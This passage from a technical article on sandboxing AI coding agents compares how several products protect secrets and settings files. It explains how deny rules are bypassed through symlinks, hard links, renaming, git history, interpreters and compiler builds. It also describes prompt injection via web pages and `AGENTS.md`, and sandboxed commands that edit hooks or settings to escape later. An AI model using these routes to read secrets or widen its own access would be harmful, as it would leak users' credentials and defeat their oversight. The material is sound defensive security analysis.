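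But leaks are harder to undo than bad writes. With some preparation, a user can make almost any change to files reversible. Sandlock, for example, can keep a command's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts or discards them, so a folder isn't really deleted until the user accepts. A network request can't be recalled once it has been sent. Wang and Zheng note that Sandlock doesn't hold back network traffic the way it does file changes, and they suggest holding outgoing requests until the user accepts the command's results.

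After a leak, the best Ana can do is make the leaked information useless, and only if she knows about the leak. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss systems that reliably record a compromise instead of preventing it. Their example is a tactical plan, which a commander can replace if he knows the enemy has seen it. Ana can also replace an SSH key within minutes, but when reads are open, a command that reads the key causes no error and usually leaves no record, so she may not know she needs to. She can't replace a customer's medical history even if she knows it has leaked.

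The defaults therefore protect more strongly against harm from writes, which is easier to reverse than harm from reads. This is defensible if bad writes are much more common than bad reads, as they are in Zhong and colleagues' sample, or if the network rules stop the agent from sending out what it reads.

### The Bell–LaPadula and Biba models

In the 1970s, researchers working for the US military developed formal models of both kinds of protection. The Bell–LaPadula model deals with confidentiality. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, laid its foundations. In the finished model, every program *s* and every file *o* has a secrecy level *L*, and two rules apply:

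- *s* may read *o* only if *L*(*o*) ≤ *L*(*s*). A program can't read files above its level.
- *s* may write to *o* only if *L*(*s*) ≤ *L*(*o*). A program can't write to files below its level.

The rule on writing prevents a program that has read a secret from copying it into a less secret file. Suppose Ana's SSH key has level 2 and her project has level 1, because she publishes the code. A command needs a level of at least 2 to read the key and at most 1 to write to the project, so no command may do both. A coding agent's default rules let every command do both, so a command could copy the key into a source file, and Ana could publish it herself with her next commit. Closing writes elsewhere on the machine doesn't prevent this, because commands can still write to the project she publishes.

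The Biba model, which deals with integrity, is named after Kenneth Biba, who wrote MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Biba saw that a single secrecy level can't describe some files. One of his examples is a database of interstate transportation routes. Many everyday programs use it, but military planners depend on it in a national emergency, so everyone should be able to read it but almost no one should be able to change it. The same is true of a shared library routine or the Python interpreter on Ana's machine. Biba therefore gave programs and files a separate integrity level, *I*, and compared several policies.

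His ring policy closely resembles the default of today's agent sandboxes. A program may read anything, but it may modify a file only if the file's integrity level is no higher than the program's (*I*(*o*) ≤ *I*(*s*)). If Ana's startup scripts and system files have level 2, and the agent's commands and her project have level 1, the commands can read everything but change only the project.

Biba acknowledged that the ring policy stops a program from directly modifying a file above its level, but not from reading corrupted data and then damaging a file it is allowed to change, so each program has to check what it reads. Prompt injection exploits this gap. Suppose a web page with hidden instructions has level 0. The agent reads the page, follows the instructions and changes a source file at level 1. Every step obeys the policy, but the page's author has influenced a file above the page's level.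 An ordinary program can check its input against a fixed format, but a language model has no equally reliable way to tell an instruction from the text around it.

The strict integrity policy closes the gap with a rule that *s* may read *o* only if *I*(*s*) ≤ *I*(*o*). If information passes from a file *o*₁ through a program *s* into a file *o*₂, this rule requires *I*(*s*) ≤ *I*(*o*₁), and the rule on writing requires *I*(*o*₂) ≤ *I*(*s*). So *I*(*o*₂) ≤ *I*(*o*₁), and the same holds for a chain of any length, which means nothing on the web page can reach the project. Biba acknowledged that the policy makes many files unreadable. A coding agent under it couldn't read web pages, bug reports from strangers or most downloaded packages, so it would be of little use.

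Biba also considered a compromise, the low-water mark policy, in which a program may read any file, but its own level drops to that of the least trustworthy file it has read. An agent that opened a stranger's bug report could then no longer edit the project until the user restarted the agent. Biba called this behavior "rather disagreeable."

None of these integrity policies would block reads of Ana's SSH key. The strict policy blocks reads of untrustworthy files, and her key is among her most trustworthy. The default sandbox is therefore a recognizable integrity policy with known limits. Neither model supports it as a confidentiality policy, and the confidentiality it does offer comes from the network rules.

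### The case for closing the home directory

Wang and Zheng reject open reads as the default. Because an agent on a developer's machine runs alongside the developer's editor, SSH keys and source code, they conclude that its sandbox "must default-deny the rest of the home directory." Their threat model assumes that the sandboxed process may run code an attacker has influenced.

That assumption changes the meaning of the 36% illustration. If the only danger is an agent that opens the wrong file by accident, one forgotten location among 20 may never matter. But malicious code can deliberately try every well-known credential location in well under a second, and it needs only one that the user forgot. Under those assumptions, it would find something on 64% of machines.

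Closing only the home directory also avoids much of the usability problem. The system directories are the hardest to list file by file, but they contain few personal secrets, so a sandbox can open them as a block. Codex has an entry for this, `:minimal`, which covers the paths that common tools need. OpenAI's example of a custom profile allows reads only there and in the workspace. OpenAI recommends opening the whole disk to reads only when a profile intentionally needs it, though its built-in `:workspace` profile does this by default. The tools and settings inside the home directory still have to be listed. The list in makandra's guide has 13 entries, and a missing entry will usually cause a command to fail, which reveals the omission.

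Users also can't safely rely on network rules to keep data confidential. Wang and Zheng point out that an agent needs to reach some services to do its work, and an attacker may be able to receive data through those same services. A read rule that stops a command from reading a key also stops the command from sending it.

The main objection to closed reads is that users may not tolerate them. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, psychological acceptability, is that a protection should be easy enough for people to routinely apply it correctly. If closed reads break Ana's first build, she may turn the sandbox off and lose the write protection too. This is a real danger in Claude Code, where the sandbox is optional, but the prediction about her behavior could be wrong. Wang and Zheng's evidence on compatibility is too limited to settle the question, because they tested a handful of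 common tools on one workstation, with a sandbox they had built themselves, and left a systematic study to future work.

Anthropic leaves reads open by default but now lets users close them with `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`. The setting stops sandboxed commands from reading home directories and mounted volumes, except for the working directories. How much this disrupts work depends on how many tools keep their files in the home directory. Users who leave the setting off rely on a complete deny list or the network rules to protect the keys in their home directory.

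## Why is it hard to keep a file secret from an agent with a shell?

Even a deny list that includes every secret file on a machine may not keep those secrets from an agent. A rule applies to a path, but the same content may be available under another path or in another form. If the harness only checks the text of commands, a differently worded command may still read the file. Some files must also stay readable to certain programs because the project won't compile or run without them, and the agent can start those programs.

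### One file, several names

A file name is a directory entry that leads the operating system to the file's data, and several names can lead to the same data. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a prototype sandbox for coding agents on macOS. To protect `.env`, the sandbox has to recognize the file even when an agent reaches it through a symbolic link, a hard link or a name with different capitalization.

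A symbolic link is a file that contains the path of another file. If `config.txt` is a symbolic link to `.env`, a program that opens `config.txt` gets the contents of `.env`. A harness that checks only the requested name against its rules allows the read. Seatbelt follows the link before it compares paths, so a rule that denies access to `.env` still applies. Under bubblewrap on Linux, the link leads to the masked path, so the command doesn't get the contents either.

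A deny rule can also fail when the path it names is a link. Many developers keep their configuration in one folder and link to it from the places where programs expect it. If Ana's `~/.aws` is a link to `~/dotfiles/aws`, a Seatbelt clause that names only `~/.aws` won't block reads of the files, because Seatbelt compares their real location. On macOS, Claude Code also denies the real location. Anthropic describes this only for a user's literal entries, so with a wildcard it is safer to list the real location as well.

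A hard link is a second directory entry for the same data, and neither entry contains a path to the other. If `CHANGELOG.txt` and `.env` are hard links to one file, a Seatbelt denial of `.env` doesn't stop a command from reading `CHANGELOG.txt`. A Linux mask also covers only the name it was made for. Commey's prototype refuses to start any program while a file in the project has more than one hard link. This also blocks harmless projects, since git can create hard links when it copies a repository on the same disk. The check also takes longer as a project grows.

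The default file system on a Mac ignores letter case, so `.ENV` opens `.env`. Seatbelt also ignored case on Commey's machine, so a rule denying access to `.env` still worked when the name was written as `.ENV`. Software that does its own path checks can get this wrong. Commey's prototype at first kept the agent's capitalization when it compared the names of new files with its rules, so it missed some files the rules should have covered.

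A command may also be able to get around a read rule by renaming the secret file. Seatbelt treats renaming a file, or adding a hard link to it, as a write, and Ana's policy blocks reads of `.env` but allows writes to it. Under the simplified Seatbelt profile shown earlier, a command could therefore give the file a name that no rule mentions and then read it. To prevent this, Commey's prototype denies writes to every file that it restricts reads of. Codex's `deny` value also blocks both reads and writes. Renaming a directory changes the path of everything inside it, so the prototype also stops programs from renaming any directory named in a restricting rule.

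### Copies of the content

Resolving links doesn't help when the secret exists as a separate copy. Git keeps every committed version of a file in a database inside the project. If Ana ever committed `.env`, the passwords stay in that database even after she deletes the file or adds it to a deny list. In the 2026 forum thread *Sandbox .cursorignore bypass*, a Cursor staff member confirmed that Cursor's sandbox hides an ignored file only at its path in the project, so committed versions stay readable. The staff member called the protection "a strong guardrail rather than a hard boundary" and recommended keeping the most sensitive values out of committed history.

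Programs also make copies that nobody intended. Editors save recovery files, backup programs duplicate whole folders, and a program that logs its configuration at startup may write a password into the log. Like the backup of Ana's SSH key in `/srv`, each copy needs its own entry on the deny list.

A secret may be in an environment variable instead of a file. Environment variables are named values that a process passes on to the processes it starts, and programs often receive passwords and access tokens this way. If Ana loads `.env` into her terminal session and then starts the agent there, the agent's commands may inherit the passwords, and no rule about files applies. Anthropic describes a separate setting in Claude Code that removes environment variables before each sandboxed command, but only those the user names.

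### Wildcards that miss files

A wildcard such as `**/*.env` saves the user from listing each file, but it still matches files only by name. It doesn't match `.env.local`, for example, which many web projects use for a developer's own passwords.

On Linux, and also on Windows, Codex may block only the matching files it finds before the sandbox starts, down to the depth set in `glob_scan_max_depth`. With a value of 3, the search would have these results in Ana's project:

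| File | Level | Found? |
|---|---|---|
| `.env` | 1 | Yes |
| `server/.env` | 2 | Yes |
| `server/billing/.env` | 3 | Yes |
| `server/billing/test/.env` | 4 | No |

As an alternative, OpenAI suggests one pattern for each level: `*.env`, `*/*.env` and `*/*/*.env`. These patterns cover the same three levels, so the fourth file is still readable, but the user can see in the configuration where the protection ends.

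Files created after the search can stay readable for a long time. If the agent starts a development server in the sandbox and Ana then creates a new `.env` in a subfolder, the server can read that file for as long as the server runs, which may be all day.

A deeper search would miss fewer files but take longer. Betts and colleagues call finding and remounting ignored files the slowest part of Cursor's Linux sandbox. It is uncertain how long the delay is. In the forum thread *Documentation feedback* (2026), a Cursor user with tens of thousands of files in a repository reported that a single wildcard delayed even a trivial command by several minutes, and that removing the wildcard ended the delay. Cursor's staff couldn't reproduce this. The user then built a test project with several hundred thousand empty files, where commands took between 15 seconds and almost a minute, but found no clear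 connection between the delay and the wildcards.

### Rules that match command text

A harness can also try to protect a file by refusing commands that would read it. But almost any program that opens files can be made to reveal their contents, and a shell can start all of them. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, records what happened when he tried to list them. Roy protects two paths in a research project from Claude Code, and over five weeks he revised his deny list four times:

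| Version | Rules | Command names covered | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 10 | |
| First revision | 488 | 128 | 118 |
| Second revision | 540 | 141 | 13 |
| Third revision | 556 | 145 | 4 |
| Fourth revision | 586 | 145 | 0 |

The number of new names fell because Roy was running out of programs he could think of, so the fall doesn't show that the list was nearly complete. An agent can write and run a new Python script that nobody could have listed in advance. Blocking Python itself would stop the agent from working on a Python project. As Commey points out, an interpreter accepts any program as input, so no check of its arguments can make it safe.

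The fourth revision stopped fifteen commands from reading the protected file. Earlier rules already kept them from reading the protected directory, but the two targets had separate lists and nothing compared them. Each rule named one command and one target, so Roy couldn't state that both targets needed the same protection. He now generates all the rules from one inventory, which prevents this kind of mistake, but the inventory still omits any program he hasn't considered.

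Claude Code's list of commands that run outside the sandbox also matches commands by their text. Anthropic notes that an entry for `docker` doesn't match a script that calls `docker` internally, or the same program under its full path. A missed match there is safe because the command stays in the sandbox, but when a deny rule misses a command it should block, the command runs.

Text rules also block harmless work. Roy found 64 refusals in seven weeks of ordinary use. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands in one line and only one had triggered a rule, but the harness refused the whole line. He attributed four refusals to the protected files, but the true number may be higher because he used this category only when no earlier one fit. Most of the others came from rules about deleting files or staying within certain directories. None blocked ordinary work on the protected files,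 though this might differ in a project whose developers edit such files daily.

These rules still help prevent accidental reads. When Roy tested two obvious ways of reading a dummy file, Claude Code refused both at the first attempt. But an agent that is determined to see the file, or that tries another method after an error, has many other ways to read it.

### What ignore files cover

Several coding assistants let users list files that the assistant should leave alone. Cursor's list is a file named `.cursorignore`, and Cursor's own descriptions of it seem to conflict. Betts and colleagues write that on Linux the sandbox makes ignored files "completely inaccessible to the sandboxed process," but Cursor's help page *Ignore files* warns that terminal commands and MCP tools may still be able to read them.

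Both are correct in different circumstances, as Cursor's staff explained in *Documentation feedback*. Cursor's built-in file tools always check the list. A terminal command has to obey it only if the command runs inside the sandbox. Another 2026 thread, *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository*, revealed a further condition. Outside a git repository, the sandbox doesn't apply the list to commands at all, because the search for ignored files could spread through a huge directory such as the user's home. The staff's answers from mid-2026 add up to this:

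| Who reads the file | Does `.cursorignore` block it? |
|---|---|
| Built-in file tools | Yes |
| Sandboxed command in a git repository | Yes, but not committed versions of the file |
| Sandboxed command in any other folder | No |
| Command outside the sandbox | No |
| MCP tools | No |

In a folder without git, Cursor doesn't warn the user that commands can read the files listed in `.cursorignore`. The user who reported this asked Cursor to make the sandbox fail with an error instead, which would be safer. For now, creating a git repository in the folder makes the sandbox apply the list. Cursor's current documentation, *Run Modes*, cautiously states that `.cursorignore` "can hide files from the agent." It also describes a "Run Everything" mode that has no sandbox, so in that mode the list restricts only the built-in tools.

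GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, has a similar feature called content exclusion, which administrators control. Roy quotes GitHub's documentation, which he consulted in October 2026, as stating that Copilot's command-line version and the agent mode in code editors don't support it. The same note appears in GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository*, but it is out of date for the command-line version. On September 2, 2026, GitHub announced in *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* that both now respect exclusions. The announcement doesn't mention agent mode in editors. In it, GitHub promises that Copilot won't use excluded files as context, but not that the operating system will stop a shell command from opening them.

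Content exclusion shares some of the difficulties of path rules. In documentation from before the September change, GitHub says that exclusions don't apply to symbolic links. It adds that a code editor may pass on information from an excluded file, such as the types of its functions or the definitions shown when a developer hovers over a name. Copilot can then receive part of the content without opening the file.

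Copilot users need a sandbox to limit the commands themselves. GitHub (2026) made one generally available on October 7. It uses the operating system's own controls on Windows, macOS and Linux to restrict which files agent-run commands can read or modify. Companies can make it mandatory.

### When a program has to read the file

Suppose Ana's sandbox hides every copy of her passwords. Her program needs those passwords to connect to its database, so it fails when the agent runs it to test a change. If she lets the program read the passwords from `.env`, the agent can get them too, because it writes the program's code and can make the program print them.

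Roy studied a version of this problem in which the reader is a compiler, the program that turns source code into an executable. He works at the University of Iowa on fluid simulation software that contains models of materials and chemical reactions, which are valuable to research groups before publication. The licenses for some of these models let a group publish results but not share the algorithms. If the agent reads the files that contain them, the contents go to the company that hosts the agent's AI model. But the software won't compile without these files, and the agent needs to compile it constantly because it uses the error messages to correct its edits.

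Roy therefore wanted the compiler, but not the agent, to be able to read the files. Besides Claude Code's permission rules and sandbox, two other things restrict the agent's access to them. A container determines the agent's user account and which folders it can see, and a file of written instructions sets out what the agent may do.

Only the written instructions can express Roy's rule, and nothing enforces them. The agent's shell starts the compiler, so both run in the same container under the same account. A request to open a file looks the same whether it comes from the compiler or the agent. The compiler then puts the content into an executable on the same machine, whereas the agent puts it into the model's context.

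Researchers call this kind of rule purpose-based access control. Roy draws on a 2008 article by Ji-Won Byun and Ninghui Li, who considered three ways for a system to learn the purpose of an access. The system can ask whoever makes the request, assign each program a fixed purpose, or try to infer the purpose. The written instructions amount to asking the agent, which works only if the agent is trustworthy. Exempting the build from the rules amounts to assigning it a purpose, but a build runs many programs and can serve many purposes. Byun and Li thought the purpose would be hard to infer accurately.

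### Fifteen ways to reach the file

Roy listed fifteen routes by which a protected file's contents could reach the model and judged whether each mechanism would refuse them in his setup. The container stopped none, because the files are inside the project folder that it makes available. The other two enforcing mechanisms covered different routes:

| Covered by | Routes | What the agent uses |
|---|---|---|
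| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 | A program on the deny list that prints the file or encodes it as text |
| Sandbox only | 7 | An interpreter, the shell's own reading features, a symbolic link, or a listed program started in an unusual way |
| Permission rules only | 1 | The built-in file-reading tool |
| Neither | 5 | A build recipe, a compiler option, the repository's history, a hook or an MCP server |

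The sandbox covers more of the routes that use shell commands, because it doesn't depend on their wording.

Two of the five uncovered routes, the hook and the MCP server, run outside the sandbox, as the built-in tool does. A third is the repository's history, which contains the same content in a location that no rule names. The other two are harder to close because they rely on access that the build needs. The compiler has to read the files, so Roy can't block every command from reading them and has to exempt the build commands by name. That exemption covers everything those commands can do. A compiler has options that print a source file instead of compiling it, and a build recipe can include a step that prints one.

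The evidence for the exact counts is limited. Fifteen routes and four mechanisms make 60 judgments, but 30 concern the container and the written instructions, which each give the same result for every route. Of the other 30, Roy took four directly from his rules and five from Anthropic's documentation, and he reached 21 by reasoning about how the mechanisms work. He ran only two of the routes. No second person checked the classification, which covers only one setup. Roy collected the routes from earlier publications, the vendor's documentation and his own configuration, so they aren't a representative sample, and "five of fifteen" doesn't mean that a third of attempts would succeed.

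A rule that names only a path applies the same way to every program, and child processes inherit the agent's permissions. A sandbox that works this way can't let a build read a file while hiding it from the agent that started the build. This main conclusion doesn't depend on the counts or on which company makes the sandbox.

### Type enforcement

Some systems can decide access by program. In 1985, Earl Boebert and Richard Kain described type enforcement, which Roy considers as a remedy. Each running program belongs to a domain, each file has a type, and a table lists what every domain may do with every type. For Roy's software, part of the table could look like this:

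| Domain | Ordinary source code | Protected models | Compiled program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and its shell | Read and write | No access | Read and run |
| Compiler | Read | Read | Write |

The system refuses any access the table doesn't list, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. An administrator can also check the whole policy by reading the table, which is hardly possible with 586 rules about command names. The Linux kernel includes a version of type enforcement called SELinux. When the agent's shell starts the compiler, SELinux can move the new process from the agent's domain into the compiler's, where it is allowed to read the models.

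Roy can't use this because it requires administrator rights on the host machine. Using a container doesn't remove that requirement, since a container shares the host's kernel. Someone who administers their own Linux machine already has those rights, so Roy limits his negative findings to ordinary users.

Administrator rights wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the agent can start the compiler and read what it prints. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program does something for a caller that the caller isn't allowed to do. Roy also examined ActPlane, a 2026 research system that applies rules to an agent and every process descended from it. In ActPlane, the compiler inherits the agent's restrictions, so it can't read the models and the build fails. An exception for the compiler would make the build work, but the agent could use the exception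 too. Roy found no system that gives the compiler access while preventing the agent from benefiting by starting it.

### A build broker

An ordinary user can get closer to the rule with a trusted broker, a separate program that does the building on the agent's behalf. The protected files belong to a second user account, and the agent can't see them at all. A build then works as follows:

1. The agent saves a version of its own code and sends the broker a request that names this version and nothing else.
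2. The broker combines that code with the protected files and builds it, using a recipe the agent can't edit.
3. The broker filters the output and returns only what the agent needs in order to continue.

This closes most of the fifteen routes, because the agent's account no longer has access to the files, whatever program it starts. The agent also can't choose the compiler's options. The protection now depends mainly on the filter in the third step. Error messages may quote lines from the protected files, but if the broker reports only whether the build succeeded, the agent loses the feedback it needs to fix its code.

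The arrangement also requires a person, rather than the agent, to maintain the build recipe. Roy recommends a broker when the protected files rarely change and are separate from the code the agent edits. A broker does not suit a group that wants the agent's help with the protected models.

### What a compiler's output reveals

Roy allows the agent to see ordinary error messages, so even his ideal rule lets some protected content through. A stricter standard, called noninterference, would require that nothing the agent sees depends on the protected files. No useful build could meet it, because even a message that the build failed can depend on what those files contain.

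In some respects, the compiled program reveals more than the error messages. It must contain the models' numerical constants because it calculates with them. It may also contain the names of routines and, if the developer asked for debugging information, file paths and tables that link the machine code to line numbers. Removing the names and debugging information leaves mainly the constants. A company that sells a program without its source code faces much the same problem, and Roy notes that a determined engineer may still reconstruct part of the method.

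Rules about opening files can't control this, because the compiler is allowed to open them and the disclosure happens afterwards. Limiting it requires filtering the build's output, and Roy doesn't offer a way to enforce such a filter. In his own setup, he records every command the agent submits but doesn't block the error messages, so files can still leak through the compiler.

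## What must the write rules protect when reads are open?

An agent with a shell can read most of the secrets on a machine, so the write and network rules have to limit what it can do with them. But the harness reads those rules from files. Claude Code and Cursor both look for sandbox settings in the home directory and in the project. A command that could edit these files could loosen the rules for later commands. The write rules therefore have to protect the sandbox's settings and any other file through which a command could gain access later, as well as the user's own work.

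### How a command can widen its own access

Claude Code has a setting, `filesystem.disabled`, that turns off the file limits and keeps the network limits. Anthropic offers it to users who want to control where commands connect rather than what they write. Suppose Ana turns it on and allows connections only to her package registry. Anthropic warns that a command can then write files that later commands run or read, and use them to widen its own access. In general terms, this takes four steps:

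1. A sandboxed command starts, such as the install script of a malicious package. By default, Claude Code runs it without a prompt because it is sandboxed.
2. The command changes a file that another program loads. No rule stops it, because the file limits are off.
3. Nothing more happens until the other program starts.
4. That program follows the new contents of the file, with more access than the command had.

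The warning names three kinds of file:

| Changed file | What loads it next | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| `~/.claude/settings.json` | Claude Code | Looser rules for later commands, or a hook that runs unsandboxed |
| A shell startup file | The next terminal Ana opens | Everything Ana's account can do |
| A program on the search path, the list of directories where a shell looks for programs | Anyone who types the program's name | The access of whoever runs it |

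Once code runs outside the sandbox, Ana's list of allowed hosts no longer applies to it. An administrator can lock that list, but Anthropic notes that this doesn't remove the risk, because the lock covers only sandboxed commands. When Ana turned off the file rules, she also weakened the network rules she meant to keep. A downloaded repository can't turn off the file rules itself, because Claude Code ignores `filesystem.disabled` in a project's settings.

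Under the default write rules, a command can't change any of these files, because they are all outside the project. A broad write grant can remove that protection. If Ana's version manager keeps Python in her home directory and she makes that folder writable so the agent can install packages, a command can also replace the interpreter, which her editor and terminal run without a sandbox.

The write rules must also protect the program that sets up the sandbox. Anthropic tells users of its standalone sandbox runtime, which can wrap the whole harness, to install it outside every path they make writable. If the runtime wraps Claude Code, the user must make `~/.claude` writable because Claude Code has to write there, and the commands it runs get the same access. Unless the user then blocks writes to the settings files, a session can leave behind hooks that run unsandboxed at the next ordinary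 launch. Sandboxing only individual commands avoids this, because the harness stays outside the sandbox and can save its settings while the commands can't.

### Protected paths inside the project

Write rules must protect settings files inside the project as well as files outside it, because harnesses, git and editors also load settings from the project folder, which the agent has to edit. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* describes a settings file inside the project that takes priority over the user's own file and can disable the sandbox entirely. Cursor blocks writes to this file regardless of the user's settings, so commands can't edit it to turn off the sandbox.

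All four products keep some paths read-only inside a writable root. The table is based on their documentation, including OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| Kind of file | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent settings | Settings, hooks, skills, agents and commands in `.claude`, plus `.mcp.json` | `.codex` and `.agents` | JSON files in `.cursor` and `.claude`, plus `.cursorignore` | None listed |
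| Git | Hooks and configuration | All of `.git` | Hooks, configuration and one attributes file | All git metadata |
| Editor settings | `.vscode` and `.idea` | None by default | `.vscode` and `.code-workspace` files | None listed |
| Shell startup files in the project | Yes | No | No | None listed |

Anthropic explains that a command able to edit the agent's settings could grant itself permissions, or add a hook or tool server that runs outside the sandbox. Git's hooks and configuration are on every list because both can make git run other programs, and Ana usually runs git in an ordinary terminal, outside the sandbox. Editor folders can define tasks that the editor runs with her full access.

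Zed stores permanent sandbox permissions in the user's settings file, which is outside the project, so the ordinary write rules protect them. But if a user approves unrestricted writes, Zed continues to block writes only to git metadata. The agent then seems able to edit the settings file, and one of the permissions in that file turns the sandbox off.

The products differ on whether an agent can write to files that contain instructions for the model. Claude Code blocks writes to its skills, agents and commands folders, while Cursor allows writes to its own folders with those names and to its rules. Writable rules let an agent record what it has learned about the project for later sessions. They also let a prompt injection save instructions that outlast the conversation in which the agent read them. None of the four lists includes `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file that many agents read when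 they start work in a project. In Zed's example, an outside contributor edits this file in a proposed code change so that the reviewer's agent uploads a secret key.

Using two agents on one project may leave Ana with another gap. Commands in Cursor's sandbox can't change Claude Code's project settings, because Cursor protects the JSON files in `.claude`. Anthropic's documented list doesn't include `.cursor` or `.codex`, so commands in Claude Code's sandbox may be able to change Cursor's or Codex's project settings.

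Vendors have also failed to properly protect paths that belong on any such list. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that Cursor before version 2.5 didn't properly protect git's settings and hooks, so a malicious agent could get code to run outside the sandbox.

### Files that don't exist yet

If a project has no settings file for the agent, a command that creates one can do as much harm as a command that edits an existing one. On a Mac, the sandbox can block this without extra work because Seatbelt checks the path when the write happens. Betts and colleagues print Cursor's Mac rules, which match `.vscode` and `.git/hooks` at any depth and so also cover a repository that a command later creates inside the project. The rules also block writes to a temporary folder whose name ends in `-cursor-zsh`, probably because Cursor keeps startup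 files for its own shell there.

Bubblewrap, by contrast, can only mount something over a file or directory that already exists. *CVE-2026-25725 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, records that Claude Code before version 2.1.2 failed to protect one of its settings files on Linux if the file was missing at startup.

Claude Code now puts an empty, read-only placeholder at each missing path while a sandboxed command runs, and removes it afterwards. If something kills the session before the cleanup, the placeholder stays, and each later session makes it read-only again when it starts. If a user then answers a permission prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code may be unable to save that choice. The command `claude doctor` lists leftover placeholders so the user can delete them.

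When a protected file doesn't exist, Codex mounts the null device over the first missing part of its path, as OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* describes. For example, if the protected file would be at `.codex/config.toml` and the project has no `.codex` folder, Codex mounts the device over `.codex`, so a command can't create the folder or anything in it.

For compatibility, Codex doesn't do this for every path it protects automatically. According to a note in *Commit Graph*, OpenAI's history of changes to Codex's code, the Linux sandbox leaves a missing `.git` or `.agents` unprotected but still blocks the creation of a missing `.codex`. A command can therefore create a git repository in a folder that has none and control the repository's hooks and configuration. If Ana later runs git there in her own terminal, git may start programs the command chose. Codex reduces the risk by recommending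 read-only mode for folders without version control.

Zed warns of the same problem on Linux, where it fixes the restrictions when it creates the sandbox. Anthropic's runtime also builds its list once, at launch. The runtime reliably covers the top of the project and does a shallow search for nested repositories, but it misses any that the session clones or creates later.

### Side effects for git

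Blocking writes to the whole `.git` directory prevents sandboxed commits, but it also stops a command from deleting the project's history. Claude Code and Cursor leave most of `.git` writable, so a command can destroy every version that Ana hasn't copied elsewhere.

Some git commands still fail in Claude Code. When Ana switches branches, git deletes the old version of each file that differs between them before writing the new one. If her team keeps editor settings or Claude's skills in the repository, some of these files are on protected paths. `git checkout` and `git merge` then stop with the error "unable to unlink old". Claude may offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, or Ana can run it herself in another terminal.

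Rules based on names can also affect harmless files. On Linux, Claude Code deletes a top-level folder named `objects` or `refs` if it appears while a sandboxed command is running, because such folders could help turn the project into a bare repository. A build that writes to a new folder called `objects` would lose its output. In the forum thread *Antigravity sandbox blocks uv cache sentinel `.git`, causing `uv run` failures*, a user of Google's Antigravity editor reports that its sandbox broke the Python tool uv because uv's cache contains marker files named `.git`, which aren't repositories.

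Failures like these can lead users to grant wider access. In the forum post *Safer local Git autonomy for sandboxed Codex without broad .git write access*, a Codex user describes being pushed toward running git by hand, approving requests repeatedly or granting more access than they wanted. The user's solution is a small tool server that can show the repository's status, summarize changes, prepare branches and commit exactly the files named in a request. It can't contact remote repositories. Like other tool servers, it runs outside the sandbox, so its safety depends on its own checks.

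### Project files that run later

Protected paths are mostly files that the agent rarely needs to change. The agent is supposed to change the rest of the project's files, and programs outside the sandbox will run many of them. Delayed execution happens when a sandboxed command writes a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs or follows. The first four rows of the table come from Zed's examples and the last from Anthropic's.

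| Project file | What runs it outside the sandbox | Does Ana have to do anything? |
|---|---|---|
| A `Makefile`, which lists build steps | `make` in her terminal | Yes |
| `build.rs`, a Rust build script | `cargo run` in her terminal | Yes |
| A Rust procedural macro, which generates code during compilation | The language server in her editor | No |
| The settings of a git submodule, a repository nested inside the project | Git, when she uses it in her terminal | Perhaps not, since some shell prompts run git every time they appear |
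| A Docker Compose file, which describes containers to start | `docker compose`, if she has excluded it from Claude Code's sandbox | Perhaps approve the command |

In the submodule example, the agent can get around Zed's protection of the project's own `.git` metadata by creating a submodule whose metadata it fully controls.

In the last row, the delay can be very short. If Ana excludes Docker from the sandbox because it doesn't work inside, the agent can write the Compose file with a sandboxed command and run it moments later with an unsandboxed one. Anthropic warns of the same risk when excluding an interpreter or a script in the project folder, and recommends narrower patterns.

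For this reason, OpenAI advises users to treat writes to scripts, build steps, package manager hooks, startup files and shared directories as sensitive. But users can't make all such files read-only. Every build tool, test runner and editor extension automatically loads its own files, and each new tool adds more to a list that Zed calls "almost endless."

Even a complete list of these files wouldn't solve the problem. Ana asked the agent to work on `main.py`, and she will run it when it is finished. If the sandbox protected every file that someone will later run, the agent couldn't write programs. A path rule also can't separate good edits from bad ones, because that depends on what the new code does. A list can at best cover files that run without the user expecting it, or that change the sandbox itself. Biba's ring policy has the same gap, since it would let Ana's terminal read and run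 a less trusted `Makefile`.

### What review, isolated builds and disposable copies add

Zed recommends reviewing the diff, the list of changed lines, before running `git commit`. This can catch an odd build step, but it may come too late, because Ana will often run `make` to test the change before she commits it, and her language server may run a new macro while she is still reading. Zed therefore also suggests disabling language servers that execute code from the project, and using a shell prompt that doesn't run programs defined by a repository. With these precautions, Ana can read the changes before anything runs them.

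A diff also leaves out files that git ignores. Many projects configure git to ignore `node_modules`, where JavaScript packages are installed, or a Python virtual environment, which contains the interpreter link and packages that Ana's editor uses. A command can change a program there without the change appearing in the diff. Anthropic advises that, after an unattended run, users review every path they kept writable and, on Linux, anything the session created. But a package folder can hold tens of thousands of files, and few people will read them, so deleting the folder and reinstalling the packages is more practical.

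Ana can also restrict building and testing to a sandbox or container, so that a malicious build step has only that environment's access. A development container can hold Claude Code, the build tools and the language servers, with the project folder mounted inside. The container's definition is usually in the project's `.devcontainer` folder, and the editor, running outside the container, uses it to set what the container can access. OpenAI's example profile keeps `.devcontainer` read-only.

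Isolated builds protect Ana's machine but not the people she shares the code with. Anthropic points out that any setup with a writable project folder lets the agent modify the code in it. If Ana pushes a bad build script, it will run on her colleagues' machines, which may have no sandbox.

With a disposable copy, the agent's changes don't reach the real project until Ana accepts them. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock does this with a separate layer, where Ana can preview the changes before she decides. Until then, her editor, shell prompt and build tools still read the old files, so nothing triggers the new ones. Sandlock records file changes itself, so its record includes changes to files that git ignores. Codex's cloud version also keeps the agent's work away from the user's files by running the agent in a container that OpenAI manages.

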